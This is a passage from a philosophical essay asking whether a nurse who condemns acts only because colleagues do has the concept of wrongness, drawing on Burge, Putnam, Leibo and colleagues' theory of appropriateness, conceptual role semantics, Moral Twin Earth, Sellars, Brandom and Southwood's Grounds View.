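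Suppose Colin believes it would be wrong to keep a diagnosis from a man only because a chaplain told him so. Many philosophers are dissatisfied when someone takes another person's word on a moral question they could have thought through. They may complain that Colin ought to have worked it out himself, or that he does not understand why the chaplain is right. But both complaints assume that Colin has a moral belief, which he could not have if he lacked the concept of wrongness. Ordinary reactions to moral deference therefore favour the view that people who defer have the concept.

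The main objection is that nobody has the authority over "wrong" that a doctor has over "arthritis". Burge's patient accepted his doctor's correction at once, and he could have found the same definition in any dictionary. But no dictionary records whether it is wrong to hide a diagnosis, and people who have studied ethics all their lives disagree about it. If Colin's chaplain and Ruth's priest give opposite answers, nobody has the job of deciding which of them used the word correctly. The nurse who objects to talking about patients in the lift may still think it is wrong after all her colleagues tell her it is fine, and unlike Burge's patient, she hasn't misunderstood a word.

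A defender of convention could reply that speakers use many words without relying on experts. Putnam says that the division of labour doesn't extend to "chair", which every speaker can apply unaided. If "wrong" resembles "chair", then Colin has to sort wrong acts from others himself, and on ordinary shifts he does this as well as Ruth does. This helps him only if using the word requires nothing more than sorting, which his critics deny.

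Another reply draws on Putnam's Twin Earth example. The liquid in Twin Earth's rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, called XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam holds that "water" already applied only to H₂O on Earth and only to XYZ on Twin Earth, because speakers meant the same liquid as the stuff around them, whatever its nature turned out to be. Everyone on Earth could therefore have mistaken a bucket of XYZ for water. *Good on Twin Earth* extends this idea to ethics, proposing that there are moral kinds, on the model of natural kinds such as water. On this view, people's current beliefs and linguistic conventions don't settle what "wrong" applies to, and the definition of a moral term has to be discovered.

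Moral kinds would allow Colin, Ruth and the nurse in the lift to think about wrongness without any experts, and would explain how the nurse can be right when all her colleagues are mistaken. But convention would have a smaller role, because it would only attach the word "wrong" to a kind, and the kind would determine which acts are wrong. The proposal also needs something in ethics to fix what "wrong" refers to, as chemical structure does for "water". Opponents use a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth to argue that nothing could do this.

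Deference does work for "wrong", but in a narrower range of cases. If a learner of English says that it was wrong of the hail to dent his car, and means it literally, any fluent speaker can correct him. He will accept that people don't use the word for weather, and that an act can't be both wrong and permitted by the same rules, as quickly as Burge's patient accepted correction. Convention seems able to settle this much of the word's meaning, but it doesn't settle whether to tell the dying man.

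### Norms as patterns of approval and disapproval

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) try to explain how people know what is appropriate in different company. Their general theory starts from what people do when they approve and disapprove, and it requires people to understand very little. Most of them work at the AI company Google DeepMind, and they deliberately describe people in terms borrowed from AI. In their model, a person decides what to do much as a language model continues a text. Her situation and relevant memories form an unfinished pattern, and she does whatever is likely to come next.

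They take their definition of convention from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. This definition doesn't mention preferences or common knowledge, so Burge's isolated society satisfies it easily. To make it precise, Leibo and colleagues imagine editing a person's memory. Let *o* be something she observes, *a* her usual response, and *m* her memory. Let *m′* be the same memory, except that wherever anyone responded to *o* with *a*, she now remembers them responding with *a′*. Leaving out one term of the notation, she is sensitive to convention if:

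p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m)

p(a | o, m′) < p(a′ | o, m′)

The first line means the edit makes her less likely to respond with *a*. The second means she is now more likely to respond with *a′* than with *a*. In the paper's example, someone who remembers people greeting each other with "duck duck duck" instead of "hello" starts saying it too. The full definition adds that the new response becomes more likely as the share of edited memories grows.

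On this theory, a norm needs sanctions, which are words or actions that convey approval or disapproval. Behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative, and if that pattern is shared widely enough to hold between strangers. People can also learn from sanctions that fall on others. If Colin hears that a student on another ward was scolded for sitting on a patient's bed, he becomes less likely to do it himself and more likely to scold the next student who does.

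Leibo and colleagues treat moral norms like other norms. They divide norms into explicit ones, which people can state in standard words, and implicit ones, which people apply by recognition, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. They use this division to explain a finding by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, who asked people about acts such as eating one's pet dog after it had died, or cleaning the toilet in private with the national flag. Some people said firmly that the act was wrong, dropped each reason they gave when the experimenter showed that it didn't apply, and kept to their verdict even when they had no reasons left. Leibo and colleagues suggest that an implicit norm produced the verdict and conflicted with an explicit norm these people also endorsed, that acts which are neither harmful nor unfair are permissible. They argue that the implicit norm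 usually prevails in private matters.

If this is how moral judgment works, then Colin is the normal case, and giving reasons is a separate skill that people often exercise after they have made up their minds. But another explanation also fits what Haidt's subjects did. They might have been responding to a real consideration, such as respect for a dead companion, that they could not put into words and that nobody in the laboratory mentioned.

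Leibo and colleagues also cite a study by Mathew and Boyd (2014), who told Turkana herders in north-west Kenya stories about cattle raids. Listeners were more willing to criticise a warrior who had let down the raiding party out of cowardice than one who had merely lacked skill, and more willing to refuse to lend the coward an animal or give him a daughter in marriage. Leibo and colleagues infer that breaking the norm is what provokes the sanctions. That seems right, but the study doesn't show whether the listeners had learned by precedent that people punish cowards or had seen that there is no point in blaming someone for what he cannot do.

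The memory test does separate Ruth from Colin. Suppose their memories are edited so that both remember their colleagues saying "that's fine" whenever a student walked in with unwashed hands. Colin will now say "that's fine". Ruth may hesitate more than she used to, but she will probably still object, because the edit hasn't changed what she knows about infection. She meets the first condition at most.

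This creates a difficulty for the theory. Leibo and colleagues exclude from conventions any pattern that people reproduce because it is better at producing some result. On a ward where every nurse was like Ruth, the staff would scold students because dirty hands infect patients, whatever the precedent. Their scolding would then not be conventional, and washing hands would not be a norm, although it is hard to think of a ward with a firmer one. Leibo and colleagues could answer that convention still determines whether the staff express disapproval with a frown or a formal complaint. That is true, but it doesn't explain why they disapprove of dirty hands.

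They also don't claim that "wrong" means "subject to sanctions". They are explaining what causes people's judgements and behaviour, and they say that a shared sense of what is appropriate can "stabilize bad behavior". "Bad" here cannot mean "discouraged by the group", because a group with stable bad behaviour may well encourage it. So even if their theory accounts for every verdict Colin gives, it leaves open what he is thinking when he gives it. Researchers can test the causal part of the theory on language models by teaching them arbitrary norms.

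### Speaking without accepting the norm

One objection to the case for convention is that Colin doesn't really use "wrong" but only reports how other people use it. The English philosopher R. M. Hare described such a use in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A nurse who thinks the badge rule is silly may tell a new colleague, "You ought to wear it on the left," meaning only that the staff here insist on it. Hare called this an inverted-commas use, as if she had put quotation marks around "ought", because she alludes to other people's value judgments without making one herself.

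Colin scolds students because he objects to what they do, and he is ashamed when he forgets to wash. He is condemning these things himself, not just reporting that others condemn them. If he were only reporting, his use of the word would depend on someone else using it in earnest, and if everyone on the ward did the same, each would be reporting a condemnation that none of them had made. A ward full of people like Colin would really condemn things, even if each had learned from the others what to condemn.

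Hart's distinction between two points of view confirms that Colin does more than report rules. Someone who takes the external point of view observes a group's rules without accepting them. Hart's example is a person who watches traffic lights and treats red as a sign that cars will probably stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. A better-informed observer might add that the drivers regard red as a reason to stop, but still not regard it as one himself. People who accept the rules take the internal point of view, and Colin is one of them. He learns what is wrong by watching for disapproval, as an outside observer would, but he uses what he learns to guide himself and criticise others.

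Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who had studied under Hart, pointed out in the 1970s that some statements don't fit either description. Suppose that a guest who eats meat goes to a dinner party with a vegetarian friend, tastes a stew, notices bacon in it and tells her, "You shouldn't eat this." He is telling her what she should do from the point of view of a norm that she accepts and he doesn't. He isn't predicting that other vegetarians will disapprove, and he isn't just reporting what she believes, since she doesn't yet know about the bacon. Raz called such statements detached. In another of his examples, a Catholic expert on Jewish law advises a Jew about what it requires.

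The guest may understand his friend's norm completely. If she avoids meat because she objects to killing animals, he can work out that she shouldn't have the jelly, because its gelatine comes from pigs' bones, and that she might accept meat grown from cells in a laboratory. If she avoids meat for her heart, he can work out that a spoonful of jelly won't matter. He can explain her reasons as well as she can, and also explain why they don't persuade him.

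A guest who had known her for less time might have only a list of the foods she refuses, and he would also be right about the bacon. So detached statements don't require a grasp of the norm's justification any more than they require acceptance of the norm. But the first guest is Colin's opposite. He could write a good defence of vegetarianism and still eat meat, whereas Colin accepts the rule about hands but cannot say what it is for.

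## The case that dispositions are enough

When Colin decides that something is wrong, he stops doing it, objects when students do it and feels ashamed if he forgets. Philosophers who think dispositions are enough hold that tendencies like these give him the concept of wrongness. They care more about what he thinks and does after calling an act wrong than about how he learned which acts to condemn or whether he could defend his verdicts.

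Most of them rely on a theory called conceptual role semantics. On this theory, a concept is the concept it is because of its conceptual role, which is its pattern of inferences, evidence and action. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, all versions locate meaning in what people do with a word or thought. Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, argues for the theory using the concept of grass. To explain this concept, we look at people who understand what grass is and ask how they differ from people who don't. One difference is that they will conclude that anything that is grass is a plant. If a man had no tendency to draw any sensible conclusion from "that's grass", we would have no grounds for saying he was thinking about grass.

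### From "and" to "ought"

Christopher Peacocke gave the standard example in 1992. On his account, a person has the concept *and* if she finds three inferences compelling:

From *p* and *q*, infer *p and q*.

From *p and q*, infer *p*.

From *p and q*, infer *q*.

Brown, in *Conceptual Role Expressivism and Defective Concepts*, adds that a thinker must find the three inference rules for "and" compelling without deriving them from anything else. A child who hears that the soup is hot and salty, and concludes that it is hot, is using one of these rules. Logicians trust the rules because "*p* and *q*" is true exactly when both parts are true, so the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, but the child doesn't need to know this. Peacocke thus separates having a concept from knowing what justifies its rules, and a dispositional theorist wants to do the same for "wrong".

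Some sets of rules don't produce a usable concept. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which lets people infer "*p* tonk *q*" from *p*, and *q* from "*p* tonk *q*". A nurse who used it could infer "The kettle is on tonk the ward is on fire" from "The kettle is on", and then infer "The ward is on fire". Peacocke can exclude tonk because no way of assigning truth and falsehood to "*p* tonk *q*" would make both inferences valid.

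Ralph Wedgwood's *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001) applied this approach to ethics, arguing that moral terms get their meaning from their role in practical reasoning. He started with the thought that, all things considered, one act is a better thing for me to do than another. Accepting this thought commits a person to intending to do the better act if she does either. By "commits" Wedgwood means that if it is rational for her to accept the thought, it is rational for her to have the intention. In 2007 he gave a similar rule for the practical "ought", which Brown sets out in terms of plans:

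When I accept that, for me and now, it ought to be that *p*, I make *p* part of my ideal plan about what to do now.

A person's ideal plan is the one she would have if she were not ignorant or uncertain about what to do in her situation. If Colin thinks he ought to wash his hands before he sees the next patient, he has to make washing part of his ideal plan.

Wedgwood asks for more than a habit of planning in this way. As Sinclair explains, people who have the concept don't follow the rule by accident or because they have some separate justification for doing so, and at some level they grasp that it is basic. A student who plans to do whatever he thinks he ought to do, but only because his father pays him for it, lacks the mastery that Wedgwood requires. Colin may well have it, because he has to grasp how "ought" bears on planning, not why nurses ought to wash. The rule applies only after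 he has made his judgment, whether he made it by reading a textbook on infection or by watching his colleagues' faces.

Some lists of dispositions also include ways of arriving at the judgment. Chrisman (2017), in *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics*, sketches such a list for "wrong" on behalf of Simon Blackburn. People with the concept tend to move from believing that something causes unnecessary suffering to believing that it is wrong, and then to intending not to do it and preferring that others not do it. If the step from suffering to wrongness is essential, Colin needs to respond to at least one thing that counts against an act regardless of what his colleagues say. We would then want to know whether he would think it wrong to leave patients in needless pain on a ward where everyone did so.

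But the step may not be essential. Chrisman points out that a theorist needs some way to distinguish the core of a word's role from everything else speakers are disposed to do with it. Brown describes a Kantian who thinks it wrong to violate the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, and an egoist who thinks it wrong for anyone to neglect his own interests. They respond to different features of acts, yet they seem to disagree about what is wrong. If having the concept required counting suffering against an act, an egoist indifferent to other people's suffering would have no view about wrongness. Brown's example is a good reason to keep moral considerations out of the core, but doing so removes the one item on the list that might have distinguished Ruth from Colin.

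### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

On Gibbard's later theory, a normative belief is something like a plan, and people can make plans for situations they will never be in. Gibbard thinks that we ought to believe in natural selection, given our evidence, but that the philosopher David Hume, who died in 1776, should not have believed in it, given his. Roughly, Gibbard is expressing one plan for having our evidence and another for having Hume's. In the same way, Colin's belief that surgeons ought to scrub up to the elbow may be a plan for being a surgeon, though he will never be one.

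In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard had distinguished accepting a norm from merely being in its grip. His example was Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 volunteers continued to the highest setting, although many were badly distressed. Gibbard suggested that such people accept a norm against hurting others but are in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperation. A norm that has someone in its grip shapes what he does and feels. To accept it, he must also be prepared to avow it when people discuss what to do, and once he takes a position, others can demand that he be consistent.

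Colin may be in the grip of a norm about how close people should stand when they talk. He steps back when a stranger comes too near, but he has never had an opinion about it. By contrast, he accepts the norm about hands. He defends it when it comes up, and he would be embarrassed if someone showed that he had excused a friend for breaking it.

Gibbard's account of acceptance comes closer to requiring reasons than Wedgwood's rule does, because other people can ask someone who takes a position to defend it. But Colin doesn't need a good defence. He can be consistent by condemning whatever his colleagues condemn, and if a student asks him why, he can say that this is what he does.

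### The missionary and Moral Twin Earth

The main argument for these views is that people can disagree about what is good even if they apply the word to entirely different things. In *The Language of Morals*, R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book, from which he learns that their word for "good" happens to be "good" as well. Both he and the islanders use it as their most general word for commending things. The missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle, and the islanders apply it to people who are bold and collect a lot of scalps. They find his choices strange, but they understand that he is commending people they wouldn't.

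Suppose instead that each community's conventions about what to call "good" determined the word's meaning. It would then mean something like "gentle" for the missionary and "rich in scalps" for the islanders. If he called a gentle man with no scalps good and they denied it, both sides would be right and they would not be disagreeing. A translator who defined the islanders' word as "rich in scalps" would correctly record whom they call good, but a reader of the dictionary would not learn that they were praising anyone.

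Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made a similar argument in the early 1990s using a case called Moral Twin Earth. In Sinclair's version, people on Earth think of acts as right mainly because of a consequentialist property, C, which depends on the acts' results. On Moral Twin Earth, the cause is a different property, D, which depends on duties. On both planets people decide what to do by asking what is right, and they usually let the answer override everything else. Suppose a woman on Earth thinks an act that has C but not D is right, and her twin thinks it isn't. If "right" referred to C on Earth and D on Twin Earth, both would be thinking something true.

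This would be natural to say about "water", since people on the two planets use that word for different liquids. But when the woman and her twin argue about what is right, they seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons concluded that "right" doesn't get its meaning from whatever property causes people to use it.

Colin could find himself in a similar position on Earth. Suppose he moves to a hospital where the staff see nothing wrong with discussing diagnoses in the lift but condemn nurses who correct a doctor in front of patients. Within a month he has adopted their verdicts. If "wrong" just meant "condemned by the people I work with", he wouldn't have changed his mind about anything, just as a man who moves from Leeds to York doesn't change his mind about which city is "here". A dispositional theorist can say that Colin has changed his mind, because the word guides his conduct in the same way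 at both hospitals.

These cases count against appeals to conventions about which things to call good or wrong. A defender of convention can still accept Hare's story if he relies only on the convention of using those sounds to commend or condemn, since the cases don't count against that one.

People can also disagree without sharing a concept. Two patients disagree about a window if one wants it open and the other wants it shut, even if they have no language in common. Sinclair explains the disagreement on Moral Twin Earth in much the same way. The woman and her twin have opposed attitudes to the act, and each may want to change the other's. This account is plausible, but it makes Moral Twin Earth weaker evidence that they share a concept. *Good on Twin Earth* offers an explanation that doesn't rely on attitudes. If definitions of moral terms are discoveries, both sides may be trying to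 define the same thing, and at least one of them has it wrong.

### Whether the role fixes what the word refers to

In 2017, Matti Eklund asked whether two communities that use "right" to guide action in the same way could still use it to refer to different properties. Schroeter and Schroeter (2021) explain in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?* why this possibility is a problem for realists who think that reality itself favours some ways of acting. A realist will want to ask whose word picks out what reality favours, but she can't do this by asking which acts are really right, because the "right" in her question is already her own community's word.

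Eklund thinks her only reasonable way out is a thesis he calls referential normativity, which says that if two predicates have the same normative role by convention, that role makes them refer to the same property. He doesn't commit himself to it, but if it is true, the missionary and the islanders are talking about the same property, and Colin may be too, even if he has no idea what makes acts right.

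Wedgwood had already suggested how a word's role in reasoning could determine what it refers to. Just as "and" stands for whatever makes its inferences valid, he proposed, "better for me to do" stands for the relation between two acts that makes it correct to prefer one to the other. Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, objected that such a role is too little to determine a reference. Sinclair agrees, because a person can satisfy Wedgwood's rule just by having the right connections among her own thoughts and intentions, without being sensitive to anything in the outside world. When a word refers to a property in the world, competent speakers are normally somewhat sensitive to that property.

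Wedgwood could answer that something else helps to fix the reference. If this is contact with the world, such as C's influence on people's judgments, Moral Twin Earth counts against this answer. If it is something that thinkers don't have to master, two concepts could require the same abilities even though only one referred to a property. Sinclair finds this implausible. He concludes that moral concepts do not refer to properties that are genuinely part of the world, and that their connection to motivation distinguishes them.

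In their 2021 paper, Schroeter and Schroeter imagine four people, each from a separate community, who let a word "N" guide their choices and feelings in the same way. Anne applies it only to selfless charity, Beth to wanton cruelty, Chris to satisfying his current whims and Doug to eating pizza. Taking "N" to refer to maximising happiness may help us understand Anne's reasoning, but not Beth's or Doug's. Doug could also fairly complain that nothing in his use of the word commits him to this standard. Schroeter and Schroeter then add that all four use "N" in logical arguments and revise their judgments to keep them coherent. They accept that this would make it reasonable to treat "N" as a word that is supposed to refer to something, but it still wouldn't determine which property.

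Robbie Williams defended something like Eklund's thesis in 2018. He holds that we should interpret people's words in the way that makes their conduct most reasonable. If Doug blames people for whatever he calls wrong, and the acts that really deserve blame are violations of the categorical imperative, then his word "wrong" refers to those violations, even if he has never heard of Kant. Schroeter and Schroeter reply that Williams has to treat the link between "wrong" and blame as a definition, and everything Doug uses to decide which acts are wrong as irrelevant. This is a strong assumption about the psychology of ordinary speakers, and it seems false of Ruth, who is as sure that needless harm to patients counts against an act as she is that wrong acts deserve blame.

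Colin might have the concept of wrongness even if Eklund's thesis is false. Sinclair, after all, denies that moral concepts refer to real properties but does not deny that people have those concepts.

### Dispositions without reflection

Schroeter and Schroeter also describe a glutton whose life revolves around pizza. If he believes that something is pizza, he wants it and plans how to get it. The word "pizza" guides him much as "good" guides other people, but it still means pizza. Dispositions to act can evidently accompany an ordinary descriptive concept. Similarly, a man might avoid whatever his colleagues condemn, scold others for doing it and feel ashamed when he slips, simply because that is how his mind works. He never wonders whether there is anything to be said for these reactions. Colin may be like this. Such a man arguably has a concept of local disapproval and a set of urges,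 but not the concept of wrongness.

We can test this by asking what would happen if the urges went away. If the glutton lost his appetite, he would still call the same food pizza. Schroeter and Schroeter contrast him with someone on Moral Twin Earth who would change her mind about which acts were right if her priorities changed. Suppose Colin stopped caring what his colleagues condemned. If he still called unwashed hands wrong just because his colleagues condemned them, he would be using "wrong" much as the glutton uses "pizza".

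Brown asks whether having a practical role is enough to make something a concept. Adapting an example by James Dreier, he imagines a concept *hiyo* that a person applies to people she wants to accost and withholds from everyone else. The rules for using it are clear, but nobody knows what it would be to think that if Bob is hiyo, then a dingo is near. Perhaps there is no such concept, or perhaps "hiyo" just means "someone I want to accost". Wedgwood can say that a practical role produces a proper concept only if some property would make it correct to follow the rules. Brown argues that expressivists need a different answer, because they explain normative concepts by their role in guiding action and deny that these concepts represent anything.

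Wedgwood can also point out that his rule concerns what is rational. The glutton isn't irrational if he sees a pizza and leaves it alone, but someone is irrational if she thinks she ought to do something and doesn't plan to do it. This distinguishes "pizza" from "ought", but we can't use it to determine which kind of concept Colin has, because whether he is irrational when he fails to plan depends on whether he was thinking about what he ought to do or only about what his colleagues condemn.

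A better reply is to require more dispositions. In 1903 G. E. Moore observed that whatever description someone offers as a definition of "good", people can sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. Sinclair reports a practical version of this point, on which a rational person can say "So what?" when she hears that an act is unpleasant, but not when she hears that it is wrong. So a dispositional theorist could require Colin to treat "My colleagues condemn it, but so what?" as sensible, and not to shrug off "It's wrong" in the same way. This requirement would exclude the man who has only urges, and Colin could meet it without knowing what is wrong with unwashed hands. But if he also tends to ask whether his colleagues are right, and to change his mind when he hears something relevant, he is already responding to reasons.

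### The amoralist

The objection so far has been that someone might have the dispositions without the concept. The amoralist seems to show that the reverse is possible too, because he judges acts wrong but is not moved at all. Suppose Ruth burns out after twenty years on the ward. She still understands how infections spread and still thinks it wrong to see patients with unwashed hands, but she no longer washes hers, objects when others don't, or feels ashamed. If having the concept of wrongness requires these dispositions, Ruth has lost it, even though she has forgotten nothing about infection or why patients matter.

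Chrisman distinguishes two ways to connect moral thought with action. On the causal version, someone who thinks she ought to do something tends to do it, other things being equal. Ruth may still have this tendency, but exhaustion blocks it. On the normative version, thinking that she ought to do something commits her to doing it, whether or not she feels moved. If Ruth is indifferent, she fails to do what her judgment commits her to, but this doesn't show that she lacks the concept. Wedgwood's theory includes a disposition as well as a commitment, so he still has to say that Ruth has the disposition and that something is blocking it.

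It also matters whether the amoralist uses "wrong" or "ought", because Wedgwood's rule is about what a person ought to do all things considered. A woman who thinks it wrong to take the money, but concludes that she ought to take it anyway and plans to, is not a counterexample. To be one, she would have to conclude that she ought to leave the money and then not plan to leave it, without any sense of conflict. Such a person is much harder to imagine than someone who doesn't care about morality.

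A man who has never cared about morality probably doesn't have a blocked tendency to care about it. Hare could say this man uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. David Brink objected in the 1980s that an amoralist need not be reporting anyone's opinions, since he might think most people are mistaken about morality, work out a better view and still not care.

Michael Smith replied in 1994 with the example of a woman blind from birth who applies colour words correctly because a machine lets her feel on her skin how surfaces reflect light. Some people will say she has the concept of red, while others will say nobody fully has it without being able to see red. Her accurate use of the word doesn't settle the question, just as the amoralist's accurate use of moral words doesn't settle whether he has moral concepts. Smith's comparison is a fair answer to anyone who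 thinks the amoralist is obviously competent, but it doesn't show that the amoralist lacks those concepts. Studies of psychopaths may help establish whether real amoralists exist.

Mark Greenberg argued in *Moral Concepts and Motivation* (2009) that a person can have a moral concept without the usual motivation because she understands it only partly or defers to others about it. He extends Burge's argument about a patient who misunderstands the word "arthritis". Suppose a bad lecture convinces a student that "wrong" merely classifies acts, as "illegal" classifies chess moves, and that people have no reason to avoid acts they think are wrong. She loses all inclination to avoid the acts she calls wrong, but she still intends to use the word as other people do and would accept correction if shown that she had misunderstood it. Like Burge's patient, she is mistaken about what her word means but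 still has beliefs that involve the concept, though being motivated may be part of fully mastering it.

A conceptual role theorist can accept this by saying that the role describes full mastery of the concept. People like the student then borrow the concept from speakers who have the usual dispositions. Not everyone can borrow, so some speakers must have those dispositions. But if the student can borrow the concept without the motivation, Colin can presumably borrow it without knowing the reasons. His critics would then have to say that he has the concept of wrongness but has not fully mastered it.

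## The case that grasp of justification is needed

People can do what a rule requires without knowing the rule. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished behaviour that fits a rule, behaviour that exists because of the rule's pattern, and behaviour that obeys the rule. A visitor who rinses spilt coffee off his hands before entering a patient's room does what the ward's rule requires by accident. Ruth and Colin obey the rule because they know what it requires and intend to follow it.

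Sellars illustrated the case in between with a honeybee that returns from a clover field and dances, its turns and wiggles showing the other bees where to fly. The bee has no idea of the dance as a whole and doesn't intend to perform it, but its steps are not an accident either, since bees that danced this way helped their hives survive. Sellars called such behaviour pattern-governed. In a 1974 definition quoted by Auerbach in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, he explained that the behaviour shows a pattern because the tendency to produce it "has been selectively reinforced", and not because anyone intends the pattern.

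Sellars needed this idea to explain how anyone learns a first language. If children learned to speak by obeying rules, they would first have to understand the rules, which would take another language with rules of its own. This regress closely resembles Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations. Sellars's answer was that adults who already know the rules train the child until her responses fit the pattern. He later distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. "Clocks ought to strike on the hour" is of the second kind, and clockmakers have to act on it because clocks can't follow rules. Similarly, "children ought to call red things red" is a rule for the parents to act on, and at first only they obey a rule. The child begins to obey rules too once she can use them herself to criticise what she and others say.

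People who think that using "wrong" requires a grasp of justification can admit that everyone begins with trained responses. But Colin, who obeys the rule about hands, is well past that stage. They have to show that a speaker can know a rule and apply it on purpose, and still not understand what he is saying when he calls a breach of it wrong.

### The parrot and the student

The American philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of meaning on Sellars's work. He imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a human observer, just as a thermostat may be as reliable as a person who says that it is cold. But the parrot and the thermostat don't understand their responses, which mean something only to us. Following Sellars, Brandom thinks a response expresses a concept only if it has a role in making claims and in giving and asking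 for reasons. A woman who says "That's red" can conclude that the thing is coloured and isn't green, and she will take her words back if she learns that the lamp has a red bulb. Brandom takes grasping the concept to be practical mastery of such inferences, which the parrot lacks.

Brandom describes this mastery in terms of commitments and entitlements. Someone who makes a claim commits herself to it and to whatever follows from it. She is entitled to the claim if she is in a position to make it. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one removes entitlement to the other. People usually treat a speaker as entitled until somebody raises a proper challenge. She can then give a reason, point out that she is a reliable observer of such things, or refer the challenger to the person who told her. Everyone in the conversation keeps score by tracking what each speaker is committed and entitled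 to, and each new claim changes the score.

Suppose Ruth, a senior nurse, stops a student at the door of a side room and tells him it would be wrong to go in with unwashed hands. The student takes this to commit her also to thinking that he should not go in yet and that it would be wrong for her to go in unwashed. He treats her as entitled to say it because senior nurses usually know these things.

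Then the student says that the consultant walked straight in this morning and nobody objected. If Ruth thinks that was fine, she has to withdraw one of her claims or find a difference between the cases. She says that the consultant was wrong too. When the student asks why, Ruth explains that hands carry bacteria from one patient to the next, and that the man in this room has a fresh surgical wound.

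By giving a reason, Ruth has taken on further commitments, which the student can use to challenge her. He says he cleaned his hands with alcohol gel a minute ago. Although the rule on the wall says "wash", Ruth has to recognise this as a good challenge, because gel kills most of the bacteria she is worried about. She answers that gel would usually do, but this patient also has *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection whose spores survive alcohol, so the student needs soap and water. If he had said that nobody was looking, she could have dismissed this, because it doesn't affect whether the patient catches anything.

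Colin could manage part of this conversation. He can see that he shouldn't condemn the student and excuse the consultant. If the student asks about gel, Colin can send him to the infection-control nurse, which Brandom counts as a proper way to defend a claim. But Colin's own reason is that people here don't do it. If the student asks whether unwashed hands would be all right on a ward where the staff had given up washing, this reason commits Colin to saying yes, while Ruth's commits her to saying no. Colin may also need to see how his colleagues react before he can tell that the remark about gel is a serious challenge and the remark about nobody looking isn't.

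Brandom's theory clearly excludes the parrot, but it is much less clear that it excludes Colin. The theory sets no minimum number of inferences that a speaker must master, and it allows people to commit themselves to more than they know. Someone who calls a coin copper is committed to its melting at about 1,085 °C, even if he has never thought about melting points. Perhaps Colin is similarly committed to everything that follows from calling an act wrong, in which case he has made the same claim as Ruth and is just bad at defending it.

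What Brandom says about "ought" gives Colin's critics more to work with. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he compares two pieces of practical reasoning:

I am a bank employee going to work, so I shall wear a necktie.

Repeating the gossip would harm someone, to no purpose, so I shall not repeat the gossip.

Someone who endorses the necktie inference has to endorse it for every employee of the bank, while someone who endorses the gossip inference has to endorse it for everybody. Brandom thinks people use words like "ought" to make such endorsements explicit, so a listener can ask which kind of inference a speaker is endorsing. The badge rule is like the necktie inference and the rule about hands is like the gossip inference, but Colin treats both rules like the necktie inference.

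### What a judgment rests on

Southwood's 2011 article treats the same difference as a difference in the kind of judgment a speaker has made. He rejects two other ways to separate moral judgments from conventional ones. One is the Form View, which holds that moral judgments are universal or unconditional and conventional ones aren't. But people sometimes demand that the whole world follow their own group's customs. Their principle is universal, even though the only reason they can give for it is that their group does things this way.

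The Content View holds that moral and conventional judgments are about different things, such as respect for persons and respect for tradition, respectively. According to Jotwell, Southwood objects that a judgment can have moral content even when the speaker justifies it by appeal to law or custom. For example, Colin might say that it is wrong to humiliate patients, which sounds like a moral judgment, but believe it only because the hospital's code of conduct forbids it.

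Under Southwood's alternative, the Grounds View, Colin's two judgments are both conventional because both rest on what his colleagues do. The relevant grounds are those the speaker has in mind or would give if pressed. A moral judgment can rest on a social practice only derivatively, when the practice creates the conditions under which some other principle applies. For example, it is wrong to drive on the right in Britain because other people drive on the left and you might kill them. The practice matters here, but the principle that you shouldn't endanger people doesn't rest on it.

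Southwood restates the view in *Explaining Norms* (2013), written with Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson and Robert Goodin. Their favourite example of a social norm is the Oxford dons' rule that port is passed to the left around the table. Gaus (2014) explains in his review of the book, also titled *Explaining Norms*, that the dons' attitudes rest at least partly on the judgment that this is the done thing at Oxford.

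If the Grounds View is right, nobody can make a moral judgment without taking it to have a certain kind of justification. The justification needn't be correct. The nurse who believes in foul vapours meets the requirement, because that ground doesn't depend on what nurses do. Colin could meet it with even less, by thinking, "My colleagues are all against this, so there must be something bad about it that I don't know." He would then be treating their disapproval as evidence that the act is wrong, not as what makes it wrong. But his actual answer is only that they disapprove.

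This doesn't yet show that Ruth and Colin have different concepts. In his Jotwell review, W. A. Edmundson points out that Southwood is classifying acts of judging, not the propositions judged. Two people might judge the same proposition in different ways, just as one person can believe a bridge is safe because she inspected it and another because he read about it.

A critic of Colin can close this gap with Brandom's theory. If a claim's content depends on what supports it and what follows from it, its grounds can affect that content. Ruth's and Colin's grounds have different consequences for a ward that has given up washing and for who may complain. Southwood, as quoted in *Validity, Standing, Community* (Borman 2024), thinks that breaking a conventional norm makes someone answerable to the group, while breaking a moral norm gives "other individuals in general" a legitimate complaint. On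 Ruth's understanding, a patient's daughter visiting from abroad can object to a nurse's dirty hands, but on Colin's she has no more standing to do so than to complain about the badges.

I think this is the best argument that Colin lacks Ruth's concept, but it needs both parts.

Someone who rejects Brandom's theory can accept everything Southwood says and conclude only that Colin uses a shared concept to make a different kind of judgment.

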